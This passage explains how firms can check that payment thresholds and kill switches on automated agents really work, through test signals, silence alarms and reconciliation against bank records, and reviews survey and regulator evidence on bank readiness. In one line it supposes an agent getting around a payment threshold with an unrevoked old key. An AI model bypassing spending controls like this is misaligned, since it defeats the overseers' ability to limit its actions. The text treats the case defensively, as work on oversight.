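A better method is to send a test signal through the whole control regularly. Every hour, for example, a program could submit a small payment that exceeds a special test limit, which the control should block. A separate monitor, with its own login and its own way of reaching staff, raises an alarm if the block does not arrive on time. The test uses the same code as a real block but does not show that the real limit is set correctly, so the monitor should also compare the real limit with an approved copy.

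The alarm has to reach somebody who will act on it, unlike the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored. The company can test this by occasionally withholding the signal and timing how long staff take to respond. At Citigroup, a monitoring desk received alerts within seconds but did not escalate them, so a test that ended when the alert arrived would have missed that failure.

Staff can also look for controls that have blocked nothing for longer than expected. Suppose the payment threshold normally holds three payments a week, at random times. The chance of a week with no holds is about 5%, so an alarm set to go off after one such week would give two or three false alarms a year. The chance of two such weeks in a row is only about 0.25%, so two weeks is a more useful setting. The company would need to allow for holidays, when it pays fewer invoices.

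Watching for unusual silence works poorly for controls that rarely act. If a control normally blocks one payment a year, three years of silence are only as suspicious as one quiet week from the pause threshold. A kill switch may never have acted outside a test, so the company has to rely on test signals and full tests.

The third method is to reconcile payments against an independent record. Each morning, a program that the agent cannot reach could download the list of payments directly from the bank and look for any above $25,000 without a recorded approval. Such a payment means the threshold failed or the agent got around it, perhaps with an old key that nobody revoked. Test signals would not reveal that key, because they go through the control that the key bypasses.

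The record used for reconciliation has to come from outside the system under test. AllPath's own pages showed its strategies as normal while their stop-losses were inactive. Reconciliation finds a failure only after a payment has gone out, but a daily check can prevent a second month of such payments.

### How ready banks and trading firms are

In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Respondents chose one of four answers; about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% (79 people) chose kill-switch protocols. American Banker added these two figures together for its headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches or failure reporting. The headline suggests that few banks could stop a faulty AI system, which the survey doesn't support.

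The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%. Respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was well prepared, so some who chose kill switches may work at banks that have them, while some who chose regulatory reporting may work at banks without any. The survey also counted people rather than banks, so several respondents may work for the same one, and it asked about AI in general, not agents that make payments.

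Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks, added to the confusion by stating in its press release that the 34% had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey had not asked whether they were. The answers do suggest that bankers feel less ready in these two areas than in compensating customers or preparing for attacks. The two answers received 72% between them, whereas any two of the four would have received about 50% if people had chosen at random.

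For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It read their self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. It found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some lacked written testing procedures, some ran simulations that covered too few market conditions, and some had not clearly defined who was responsible for a control. The FCA later confirmed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure two of the firms improved.

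The published review does not describe the FCA triggering any control to see whether it worked. Its finding is good evidence that these firms had suitable controls and could explain them, but weaker evidence that the controls would work when needed. For example, a threshold check that misreads every amount as zero would never trigger, even if it were well documented.

After Citigroup's error caused a market fall in May 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed the same kind of controls across the EU. Their earlier evidence had come from questionnaires to a sample of firms, according to ESMA (2024). The results of the review were less reassuring than the FCA's. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It doesn't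 give the share of controls that worked when triggered.

Even with the yearly shutdown test that the EU's RTS 6 requires, a switch that breaks every five years would have a 10% chance of failing when needed. A firm whose agent trades every day has good reason to test more often. A customer choosing a broker for her agent could ask when the broker last triggered its kill switch with orders resting, and whether the trading venue confirmed that every order was gone.
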